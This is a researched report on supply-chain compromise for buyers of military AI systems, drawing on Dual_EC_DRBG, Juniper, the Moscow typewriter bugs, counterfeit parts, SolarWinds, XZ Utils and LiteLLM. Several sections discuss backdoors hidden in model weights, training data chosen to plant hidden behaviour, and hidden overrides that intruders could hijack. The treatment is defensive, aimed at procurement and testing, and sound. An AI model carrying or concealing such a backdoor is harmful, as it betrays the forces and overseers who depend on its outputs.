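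Richard George, a former technical director in the part of the NSA that protects government systems, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow. This could innocently explain why the NSA wanted the generator in the standard, but not why it rejected a neutral method for choosing Q or why it would pay a company to make the algorithm a default. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that absolute proof is almost never available in such cases, because some coincidence or mistake can usually be made to fit the facts. Military buyers will often have to decide on similarly inconclusive evidence.

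NIST could have rejected the algorithm without establishing whether it had a backdoor. Its staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. Felten argued that approval would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been honest, because suspicion alone discourages people from using a standard.

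The review also explains that NIST deferred to the NSA because NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. In one internal draft, Kelsey marked the relevant passage as "the limit of my competence" and asked someone from the NSA, among others, to check it. The NSA had given NIST both good and bad advice before. In the 1970s it improved one part of the Data Encryption Standard but pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break. An organisation without its own experts cannot tell whether the advice it receives is good or bad.

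### Juniper

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software in its NetScreen firewalls. These devices also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between an organisation's sites. The code let an intruder decrypt that traffic. According to Fortune (2015), Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the code.

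Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of Juniper's software to find out what had happened. Juniper had added Dual_EC_DRBG in 2008 with its own value of Q in place of NIST's. In 2013 it assured customers that a second generator processed the output, which would have made the known weakness harmless. But programming errors caused the software to skip the second generator. The intruder changed the encryption only by replacing the values of a few constants, including Q. The researchers put their own Q into a real device and decrypted a VPN connection just by eavesdropping on it.

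The devices kept encrypting traffic as usual, so users had no fault to report. Users could not have found the substitution by comparing Q with the value in NIST's document either, because Juniper's original value already differed from NIST's. Outsiders identified the change only after Juniper issued its repair, when they noticed, according to CIO, that the new version restored an earlier constant.

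Checkoway and colleagues do not identify the intruder. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, and dates it to 2012, based on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. It also cites employees who recalled that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual_EC_DRBG, which the Pentagon declined to discuss. The Star's 2021 reprint lists US military agencies among the customers potentially exposed. If the account is right, the Pentagon asked for a component that may later have exposed American forces to a foreign intelligence service.

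The intruder only had to replace the constant with one whose secret number they knew, because the rest of the mechanism was already in place. Someone else can therefore take over a hidden access point even if its creator keeps the original secret number perfectly safe. The same risk applies to any secret override that a government or supplier might want in a military AI model. An intruder who can alter the delivered file may be able to take over the override, and the army's testers will not look for it if nobody has told them it exists.

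### The defences cryptographers adopted

A designer can derive a constant from a published calculation that leaves no room to choose a convenient result. Kelsey notes that P and Q could have been generated this way, and that NIST's standard described a procedure for doing so, but that apparently nobody used it. Felten suggested that NIST could have generated the constants in a public ceremony.

A published procedure gives little protection if the person using it can choose the inputs. NIST also recommends a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The NSA generated several of them with a published procedure that starts from an arbitrary number, called a seed, which the NSA chose. NIST has verified the calculation but cannot say how many seeds the NSA tried. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the NSA would have had to try about a million seeds to find one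 that produced a weak curve. No such weakness is known. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses this problem in general and concludes that the effort a saboteur needs depends on which justifications the public will accept.

**Open competitions.** NIST had already used an open competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), published in 2001. Cryptographers attacked each other's proposals at public conferences, and NIST explained its criteria. The NSA submitted no candidate and later approved the winner for classified data. When NIST sought algorithms that could resist attacks by quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Kostyuk and Landau take this as evidence that most of the field was willing to work with NIST again, although Bernstein remained distrustful.

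**Independent expertise and a public record.** NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019. It now accepts proposed changes only in writing and names the NSA as designer where the NSA has contributed. Ron Rivest, another outside reviewer, wanted all communication between the two agencies about standards to be on the public record. Kelsey thought in 2015 that the procedural reforms might help but would mostly not be enough unless NIST also gained expertise and changed its culture.

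Felten recommended that standards resist backdoors technically wherever possible, so that security does not depend on trust. Applying one more irreversible step to the output of Dual_EC_DRBG would have made the secret number useless. Where designers cannot rule out a backdoor, Felten wanted NIST to disclose the possibility and tell users how to reduce the risk.

### Why weights are different from constants

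Like Dual_EC_DRBG, the base model in the invented reconnaissance system relies on numbers that someone else produced. That person may know something about the numbers that the army cannot discover by inspecting them.

Dual_EC_DRBG works equally well with almost any value of its constant Q, so its designers could have let a public rule choose one, and their refusal was a warning sign. By contrast, very few of the possible sets of weights enable a model to recognise tanks, and developers have to find them by training because no short public rule can produce them. An honest developer can explain the individual weights no better than a dishonest one can, so the lack of an explanation is not evidence against the supplier.

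The closest equivalent to a public rule would be for the developer to publish the training data, code and random starting values so that others could repeat the training. Training a large model a second time is expensive, and even an exact repetition would show only that the weights came from that data. Someone could have chosen the data to produce a hidden behaviour, just as the NSA could have chosen the seeds for its curves.

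NIST's better question also needs adapting for AI. Any base model from outside could contain a backdoor, since researchers have proved that some backdoors in models are undetectable under certain assumptions. An army that refused every model that might contain one would have no pre-trained models. It can ask instead who had the opportunity to plant a backdoor, how much harm the backdoor could do in the model's intended role, and whether a less exposed model would do the job. A small detector trained on the army's own pictures may be good enough for some tasks. The case for using one is stronger when the model's output leads directly to an attack than when an analyst checks each result.

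Some values in an AI system resemble P and Q, because a person chose them and could have chosen others. In the reconnaissance system, they include the confidence score above which the software draws a box, the size it reduces each picture to, and the rules for excluding pictures from the training set. The contractor should be able to justify each of these. If almost any value would work, as with the random seed for fine-tuning, the army can supply its own before training starts.

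| Defence | For a base model | For a shared benchmark or evaluation standard |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Does not work for weights; works for some settings | Works for drawing test items at random |
| Open competition | Compares performance, but cannot establish that hidden behaviour is absent | Works for test methods and scoring |
| Independent review | Can examine data and training decisions, but cannot explain the weights | Works if reviewers can see the test items |
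| Public record of contributions | Works for data, code and training decisions | Works |
| Technical resistance | Partial: the army can limit what the model's output sets in motion | Partial: testers can use several unrelated tests |

Competitions are less useful for models than for ciphers, partly because there is less time to test a model. Cryptographers can spend years attacking an algorithm that will stay in service for decades, but the army may replace its model every month. Cryptographers also agree on what it means to break a cipher, whereas testers have no complete list of the behaviours that a hostile model might hide.

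### Benchmarks and evaluation standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, which lets buyers compare models. An evaluation standard specifies which tests a model must pass and how to score them. Allies that use the same benchmark have the same gaps in their testing. If the benchmark's pictures include no tanks in snow, a model that misses tanks in snow may score as well as one that finds them. Buyers cannot tell from the score whether someone left those pictures out by accident or on purpose.

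A public rule works well here because one random sample of pictures is about as good as another. Testers can assemble a large pool, publish the method of drawing from it, and make the draw only after the contractor has delivered the weights. This prevents the contractor from preparing for the exact selection and the testers from choosing pictures that favour a particular supplier. Independent reviewers still have to examine the pool, because if it has no pictures of snow, the sample will have none either.

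Testers need to keep more secret than cryptographers, who publish the whole algorithm and withhold only the key. If testers published every picture, suppliers could train on them and the scores would mean little. Testers can instead publish the method and scoring code, withhold the pictures, and release a hash of the picture set in advance. Reviewers can later use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the set after seeing the results.

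An approval scheme can also repeat NIST's mistake with certification. If a defence ministry required every contractor to build on one named base model, or to use one named model to grade the others, a defect in that model would reach every approved system. A contractor who noticed the defect and switched models would fail the approval. The ministry can avoid this by accepting justified substitutes and by authorising someone to suspend a component on a credible warning, without waiting for proof of sabotage. NIST had such a warning about Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005, before it approved the standard, but did not advise users to stop using it until 2013.

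## Hardware altered before delivery

Even when a supplier is honest and the design is sound, someone can alter equipment in the factory, in a warehouse or on the way to the buyer. The buyer therefore also needs to check that the delivered equipment matches the design. In most documented cases, the buyer's routine inspection missed the alteration, and a tip, a leak, a breakdown or an explosion revealed it.

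### Bugged typewriters in Moscow

In 1984 the NSA found Soviet listening devices inside IBM Selectric typewriters at US diplomatic posts in the Soviet Union. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the agency's published history of the search, counts thirteen bugged machines in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. The first reached Moscow in late 1976 or soon after. Each device picked up what the typist wrote and sent it by radio to a nearby listening post.

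The search, known as Project GUNMAN, began with a warning from an ally. According to the Crypto Museum, the ally was France, whose intelligence service had found a bug in a teleprinter at the French embassy in Moscow in January 1983. NSA analysts examined the bug and concluded that anyone with the factories to build it had probably built more.

In February 1984, President Reagan approved the NSA's plan to replace the embassy's electronic equipment all at once and examine the old equipment in Maryland. Hardly anyone at the embassy knew the real purpose, and the ambassador told the staff they were getting an upgrade. About ten tons of equipment went in and eleven came out, most of it carried by hand because the Soviets had cut the power to the lift.

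About 25 people then X-rayed each item and compared the images with known standards. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine, and saw circuits inside a metal bar. The next morning the engineers argued about the finding, because some Selectrics had a memory that could account for additional circuits. They concluded from the circuits' location that this was probably a bug. Six of the 44 typewriters in the returned shipment were bugged. The technician said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it after so many X-rays.

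An American inspector had examined the embassy's typewriters in 1978, when some of the bugs were already in place, but he X-rayed only the parts where he expected to find a modification.

The physical evidence is very strong, since the NSA had the devices and took them apart. How the devices got into the typewriters is less certain. Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely installed them while customs officials held the shipments. Nobody could determine what the Soviets had read, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and the FBI could not establish who had used which machine.

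### Network equipment intercepted in transit

The NSA has altered other countries' equipment too. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the agency's internal newsletter, became public in May 2014 among the documents Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the devices and sent them on. One set went to Syria's state telecommunications company. Months later an implant connected back to the NSA, which found that it could also reach the records of the country's mobile network.

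The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a review of the leaked documents, adds a 2013 case in which the NSA intercepted equipment from a Chinese manufacturer that was meant for a classified telephone network. In a slide, the NSA credited analysts with working out in detail how the target bought its hardware. The review also reports, citing a source with indirect access, that France's foreign intelligence service supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004.

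The NSA documents are strong evidence that the interceptions happened, because the people responsible wrote them for colleagues. They are weaker evidence of scale. The newsletter describes such operations as some of the most productive that the hacking unit ran, but it gives no total, and its author had every reason to present the results favourably.

### The Supermicro dispute

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made in China for the American company Supermicro. It cited 17 anonymous sources and said the boards had reached about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If the report was accurate, the boards were altered at the factory, which affected many buyers.

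Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. Supermicro said an outside audit had found no such chips. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the denials, according to The Intercept, and two of the people Bloomberg had quoted by name said they were sceptical of its conclusions. The day after publication, Krebs on Security (2018) could find no corroborating account. Bruce Schneier, in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), thought the attack plausible but the story untrue. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared.

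Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021. An excerpt in Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* cites 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials and an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012. Supermicro rejected that account as well. The investigation shows that officials were suspicious, perhaps with good reason, but nobody has produced an altered board for independent examination. The claim therefore remains unproven, and a buyer should not cite it as a known compromise.

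### Counterfeit parts in American weapons

Counterfeiters alter hardware for money. The American defence industry defines counterfeit parts to include both fakes and used parts that are cleaned, relabelled and sold as new. The US Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating such parts in March 2011. At the hearing recorded in *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, said that contractors and testing companies had reported 1,800 suspected cases from a two-year period, covering about a million parts. The committee traced roughly 100 of these cases, and more than 70% led to China.

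One batch of suspect transistors passed from a dealer in Shenzhen through five other companies before it reached Raytheon, which built the parts into night-vision and targeting units for Navy helicopters. One of the five, a recycler, had received the transistors as scrap and sold them as new because they seemed to be in their original packaging. Raytheon learned about the problem from Senate investigators.

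Other fakes were found when equipment failed. In December 2009 an ice detector for the P-8A patrol aircraft failed on Boeing's flight line because a part had fallen out of its socket. BAE Systems, which made the detector, checked the rest of the batch and found dozens of used parts with new markings. Some parts that should have been virtually identical were different sizes. Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011.

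Taxpayers paid nearly $2.7 million to replace suspect memory devices in the computers of one missile defence system. Congress then made contractors responsible for such costs (Stars and Stripes, 2012).

Later audits found that the trade continued. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a fictitious company to order military-grade parts online. None of the 16 it received was legitimate, according to *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). Some vendors even supplied parts for part numbers that the investigators had made up. *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) counted 526 official reports of suspected counterfeits over five fiscal years. Officials credited better purchasing for a recent fall in reports. However, GAO found that one large agency might be under-reporting and that agencies disagreed about how much evidence a report needed.

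In May 2024 a court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to 78 months in prison for selling tens of thousands of modified, low-quality network devices as new Cisco equipment. The Justice Department's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024) states that investigators found some of the devices in classified information systems and in platforms supporting fighter jets. Customs officers had seized about 180 shipments to his companies over eight years.

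This evidence shows that low-quality parts from unknown sources could get into American weapons without anyone intending an attack on the military. A saboteur could use the same route, but none of the evidence shows that a foreign government sabotaged American weapons.

### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. Within days Lebanon's health ministry had counted 37 dead, including children, and nearly 3,000 injured. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation.

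The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that BAC Consulting, a Budapest company, had produced and sold them under licence. The Hungarian government replied that BAC was a trading intermediary with no factory in the country. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front, and former Israeli agents later told an American television interviewer that they had used front companies. Israel's responsibility is therefore certain, but most of the public details about the supply chain come from people with an interest in how the story is told.

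Telephoning Gold Apollo would have confirmed to a buyer that the licence was real, but visiting BAC's address would have shown that nothing was produced there. The radios carried the brand of Icom, a Japanese company that had stopped making that model about ten years earlier. Icom said the radios in the photographs lacked its anti-counterfeit seal. According to Reuters, Hezbollah checked the pagers with airport scanners, which raised no alarm. A general-purpose scan checks for known dangers, not for differences between the object and what the buyer ordered.

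Hezbollah had adopted pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking its phones. In looking for a safer product, it placed a large order with a seller that could identify it as the customer.

### What worked, and what it cost

The NSA found the typewriter bugs because it knew what an unaltered machine looked like. It also took apart every piece of replacement equipment before shipping it and recorded any oddities, so that staff could check for changes when the equipment came back. BAE used a cruder version of this method when it noticed that supposedly identical parts differed in size.

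Comparing equipment with a reference copy is slow and needs skilled people. The NSA used 10,000 sheets of a Polaroid film whose manufacturer made about 3,000 sheets a year. Its analysts also found that the embassy's diagrams often did not match the equipment actually delivered, so many differences were innocent. The reference must also come from somewhere the attacker did not reach. The bugged typewriters probably left IBM's factory unaltered, so another Selectric was a good reference. If an attacker had altered a whole production run, the reference would have contained the same alteration.

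Removing whole batches catches alterations that a sample could miss. If inspectors had picked five of the 44 returned typewriters at random, they would have missed all six bugged ones about 46% of the time. Removing whole batches also requires replacement equipment, which can be hard to get. The embassy needed 250 replacement typewriters, but the NSA could get only 50, which it gave to the most sensitive offices.

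A buyer also has to know where the batch is. The embassy had no central inventory. L-3 Communications, a defence contractor, had bought more than 28,000 parts from one Shenzhen dealer, of which at least 14,000 were suspect. When the Senate committee held its hearing, the company could not say whether the others were genuine or which military systems contained them. In *Pentagon can't track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds*, Peck (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon still struggled to account for parts of its most expensive aircraft.

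The NSA shipped the replacement equipment to Moscow in bags that the Soviets could not copy and marked even the staples on the crates. Light sensors recorded when anyone opened a trailer, and two couriers travelled with the load. As far as the agency knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. In 1988 the State Department opened a permanent facility to inspect and pack equipment that handles readable text before sending it abroad. Such controls do not protect against changes made before packing, and they fail if the recipient does not understand them. In 1984 a chemist from the NSA's tamper-protection programme visited a Navy ship and found that the custodian of its cipher keys had emptied the tamper-proof canister.

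An attacker who intercepts shipments has to know which ones to target. After the 2014 disclosures, Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company shipped some equipment for sensitive customers to addresses unconnected with them. A military buyer can get similar protection by ordering through a general government contract or by drawing machines at random from a large common stock. These methods cost little, but they protect only against an attacker who wants a particular customer. The buyer may also lose warranty support, and export rules for advanced chips can require the seller to name the end user. Buying anonymously through brokers is dangerous, as GAO found when its fictitious company received 16 bad parts.

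Buying only from domestic factories would remove some of these risks, but Schneier warned in *Chinese Supply Chain Hardware Attack* (2018) that it would raise prices many times over. According to a classified US intelligence estimate from 2009, which The Intercept published, even a successful ban on foreign products would leave an adversary free to use front companies and insiders in the United States.

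### AI accelerators and servers

The reconnaissance model runs on accelerators in both the data centre and the ground station. These chips do the many multiplications a model needs. Nvidia, the largest supplier, designs its accelerators in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that TSMC's Arizona plant had produced its first Blackwell-generation wafer. At that point, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

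| Part | Where it usually comes from | What the army can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | American design, mostly Taiwanese manufacture | Markings, dimensions, X-ray of the package, results on known inputs; the circuits themselves only by destroying a sample |
| Memory in the same package | Mostly South Korea | Much the same as for the accelerator |
| Circuit boards | Mostly East Asia | Photographs and X-rays compared with a reference board |
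| Assembled server | Taiwan, China, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere | Each card and cable compared with the parts list |
| Firmware | Chip and server makers, specialist software firms | A copy compared with the maker's signed version |

Even this leaves a lot unexamined. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that a modern server has dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components. In his view, only destructive testing against a good reference could show that a server was completely clean, and that reference is difficult to impossible to define. He considered vulnerable firmware on perfect hardware a much greater risk. That risk is also easier to address, because the army can copy firmware and compare it without damaging the server.

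Altered hardware can undermine an AI model even when its weights are correct. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, list three things that malicious circuits in an accelerator could do: corrupt the model, insert a backdoor, or extract information. In the reconnaissance system, that could mean missed tanks, tanks missed only under certain conditions, or a stolen model. The hash of the weights file would still match, because the damage would happen after the server loaded the file. Smith and Ingram base their list on academic research and cite no case of an accelerator sabotaged in the field.

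Ordinary hardware defects can cause errors that go unnoticed. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes gave wrong answers without warning. The army can look for wrong answers by running the same pictures through accelerators from different manufacturers, or at least from different batches, and comparing the results. Small numerical differences are normal, but if one machine detects a tank and another does not, the difference needs an explanation. This test catches only faults that show up on the chosen pictures, so it will not reveal an alteration that is triggered only in particular circumstances, or one that just copies data.

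Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, has proposed designing US government computers so that the buyer has to trust only the central processor. American companies would make that processor in the United States, and the other parts could safely come from anywhere. This is harder to do with AI because the accelerator handles the weights and the pictures, so it must be trusted too. Some accelerators can report what they are running in a form that others can verify, but that helps only if the part producing the report is sound.

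For the ground station, a reasonable plan is for the army to take servers from a large common order and keep two or three unopened as references. Technicians can X-ray and photograph the boards of the rest, compare their firmware, and record every serial number and its location. With those records, the army can withdraw a whole batch if it later receives a warning. It will also need enough spare servers to keep working in the meantime.

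### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical findings.

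Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on 5 August that the chips also have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Juniper's experience with a replaced constant supports this argument, which is a good reason not to build a kill switch but does not prove that Nvidia's chips lack one.

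On 13 August Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch illegal diversion to China. It reported that in one 2024 case they had hidden trackers inside the servers as well as in the packaging. The trackers were separate devices added to shipments, not functions of the chips, but they show that a government was willing to alter AI hardware in transit. In December Nvidia confirmed that it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install and that could help to show where a chip was. It said that the software could not control the chip. Location checks are therefore technically practical, as the Chinese regulator had suggested, but this is not evidence of a hidden control in the H20.

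No public examination of an H20 has settled the matter. China has an interest in steering its companies towards domestic chips, and Nvidia in selling its own. An army buying accelerators from any country can ask the supplier to list every function that reports a chip's location or can limit or disable it, including any that a government has required. It can then run the chips on a network with no outside connection, which makes a remote command much harder to deliver. Isolation does not remove the problem, though. The Intercept found that a 2012 version of an internal US intelligence encyclopedia listed supply chain attacks first among the threats to computers with no internet connection.

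## Software altered in its source, build or updates

Servers that match their design can still run altered software. Programmers write source code, a build system turns it into a runnable program, and a registry or update server sends the program to users. Attackers have compromised each of these stages. The best-documented cases are the NotPetya attack of 2017, the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 and the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that many AI developers use to connect programs to language models.

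### NotPetya

M.E.Doc is accounting software that Ukrainian companies use to file their taxes. In 2017, about 80% of them had it, and it was on around 1 million computers, according to Fortune (2017). On 27 June 2017, destructive malware now known as NotPetya spread from M.E.Doc across Ukraine and abroad. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The US government alert *Petya Ransomware* (CISA, 2017) explains that even the attackers probably could not have restored the files.

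The security company ESET (2017) examined all the M.E.Doc updates released that year and found a backdoor in three of them, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Eleven updates between those dates were clean. ESET thought it very unlikely that the attackers could have added the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code. The backdoor took its instructions from M.E.Doc's update server, so its traffic looked like a routine check for updates. It also collected each company's registration number, which the attackers could use to identify whose computers they had reached.

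The software's maker gave Cisco Talos (2017) access to its systems, and the investigators found that someone had logged in with an administrator's stolen credentials. For just over three hours on 27 June, the intruder redirected the update server's traffic to another machine. Customers had no obvious reason to be suspicious, because the update came from the right company and server.

Nobody reported the backdoor in the 74 days between the first altered update and the attack. Ukrainian police later said that antivirus firms had repeatedly warned the company about its security, according to International Business Times UK's *Ukraine cyber police seize servers at centre of 'Petya' outbreak* (2017). SecurityWeek reported that the company denied several times being the source of the attack before it let investigators in. The company had no server logs from April or May, so Cisco Talos could only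 assume that the earlier altered updates had worked the same way. A military buyer can require suppliers to keep such logs and give investigators immediate access to them.

Ukraine's police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies, a small share of M.E.Doc's users. The malware also spread by itself inside networks. It reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through one server in the firm's Ukrainian office, then spread through the global network in seven minutes, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers. The company estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million (*World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack*, 2017), and a former executive later put them at $350 million.

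The laboratory repeats an estimate of $10 billion in damage across at least 65 countries. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020), prosecutors put the damage to three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of the three, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost critical systems for about a week. The six Russian military intelligence officers have been charged but not tried.

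### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many US agencies used to monitor their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the first intrusion came as early as January 2019 and that the US government identified the intruder as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds began sending customers altered updates in March 2020.

The attackers changed Orion while SolarWinds was building it. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped to investigate, found a program on the build system that replaced one source file with a backdoored version when a build began and restored the original afterwards. Anyone who reviewed the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished product as usual, so the update containing the backdoor had a valid SolarWinds signature.

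SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an altered version. The White House said in February 2021 that the attackers had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of 18,000. They were spying, and read email and documents rather than destroying anything. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer who tested the update in a laboratory for a few days would probably have approved it.

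FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the compromise while investigating a theft of its own tools. Its staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account, which the employee said was not theirs. They traced the intruder to the Orion server and reverse-engineered the software. The findings became public on 13 December 2020, more than eight months after the first altered update. According to a 2023 report in Wired, the US Justice Department had noticed unusual traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020, but neither SolarWinds nor outside investigators found the cause.

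### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in nearly every Linux system. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Two of them, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux machines through their remote login service. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

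Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on databases, revealed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 in a message to a public security mailing list, in which he wrote that he was not a security researcher. He had been measuring database performance on a test version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, and noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should have and using too much processor time. He also remembered some odd errors from an automated memory check a few weeks earlier.

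The attacker was a legitimate maintainer, so the releases and their signatures were authentic and passed the usual checks. Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, where a reviewer would normally look. The rest was in files that appeared to be test data. When the memory check produced errors, Jia Tan issued a new release that avoided them.

Freund found the backdoor five weeks after the first altered release. By then it had reached test and fast-moving versions of several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most organisations run on their servers. No one is known to have used it. Most of the damage was the work needed to remove it and check everything else Jia Tan had contributed.

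### LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software packages. The altered code searched each machine it ran on for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's founders, explains how the attackers got in. LiteLLM's build system always fetched the latest version of Trivy, a scanner that looks for security flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The scanner ran in the same environment as the step that published releases, and it could read the publishing credentials stored there. Trend Micro notes that the genuine scan still ran after the theft and produced normal results. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload their own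 versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, and LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source.

An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch installed one of the altered versions six minutes after it appeared. A bug in the malicious code started thousands of processes and froze his laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his investigation with an AI coding assistant. The assistant at first concluded that the strange code was normal, but identified the malware after further questions. It also noticed that PyPI offered version 1.82.8, although the newest release in the public source was 1.82.6.

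The engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58 UTC, just over an hour after the upload. A public warning on LiteLLM's project page was less useful. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the warning and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. An intruder who controls a supplier's accounts may also control the place where users report problems, so a warning should go to the registry as well.

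LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is more credible because the engineer could still download one of them after more than an hour. Users downloaded them over 119,000 times in that period. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 over the same period, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of downloads does not show how many victims there were.

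Three days later, attackers in the same campaign published altered versions of Telnyx, a package for communications software. PyPI isolated them automatically after reports from trusted researchers, but that still took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

### How the compromises came to light

| Case | Exposed | Known to be exploited | From release to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | About 1 million computers | Over 2,000 companies in Ukraine, and others abroad | 74 days | The attack itself |
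| SolarWinds | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Over eight months | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
| XZ Utils | Users of test and fast-moving Linux versions | None | Five weeks | Slow logins |
| LiteLLM | 119,000 downloads | Thousands of companies, according to one victim | 79 minutes to the first report | A frozen laptop |

FireEye, Freund and the FutureSearch engineer all worked outside the organisations that released the altered software, and none was testing it for backdoors. Each noticed something small and kept looking into it. They were also lucky, because better-written malicious code would not have frozen the laptop or slowed the logins, and investigators had already failed once to explain Orion's odd traffic.

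An army can make such discoveries more likely by recording how its software normally behaves, including its speed, processor use and network connections, and giving someone time to investigate when any of these changes. It cannot rely on outsiders as much as the maintainers of a public package can. Thousands of people might notice a fault in a public package, but perhaps only a few dozen will use the ground station's software, on a network that outside researchers cannot see.

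### The defences that followed

After its compromise, SolarWinds began building its software in parallel on separate, short-lived systems and comparing the results, so an attacker would have to alter every copy in the same way to avoid detection. LiteLLM moved its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments and began replacing its stored credentials with short-lived ones. Had these changes been in place earlier, the altered scanner could not have taken the publishing keys. Separating these systems would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had permission to publish.

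A **reproducible build** lets other people check the build. Two builds of the same source usually differ slightly because the tools record details such as the time. Developers can remove these differences so that anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical file. An independent party can then rebuild the product and compare hashes. If someone had rebuilt Orion from its stored source on a clean system, the result would not have matched the version customers received.

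Whether an independent rebuild exposes tampering depends on the source used. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, while building from the public repository would have produced a different result. Independent rebuilding would probably have exposed the altered M.E.Doc updates too. Clean updates were released between the altered ones, which suggests that the backdoor was not in the source the programmers normally used, although nobody has published exactly how the attackers inserted it. When a supplier keeps its source secret, a buyer can ask for an independent laboratory to do the rebuilding.

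Even a simple comparison with the public source was enough to identify the altered LiteLLM packages, because they had no matching release there. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the company later checked its earlier versions by comparing each published file with the corresponding source.

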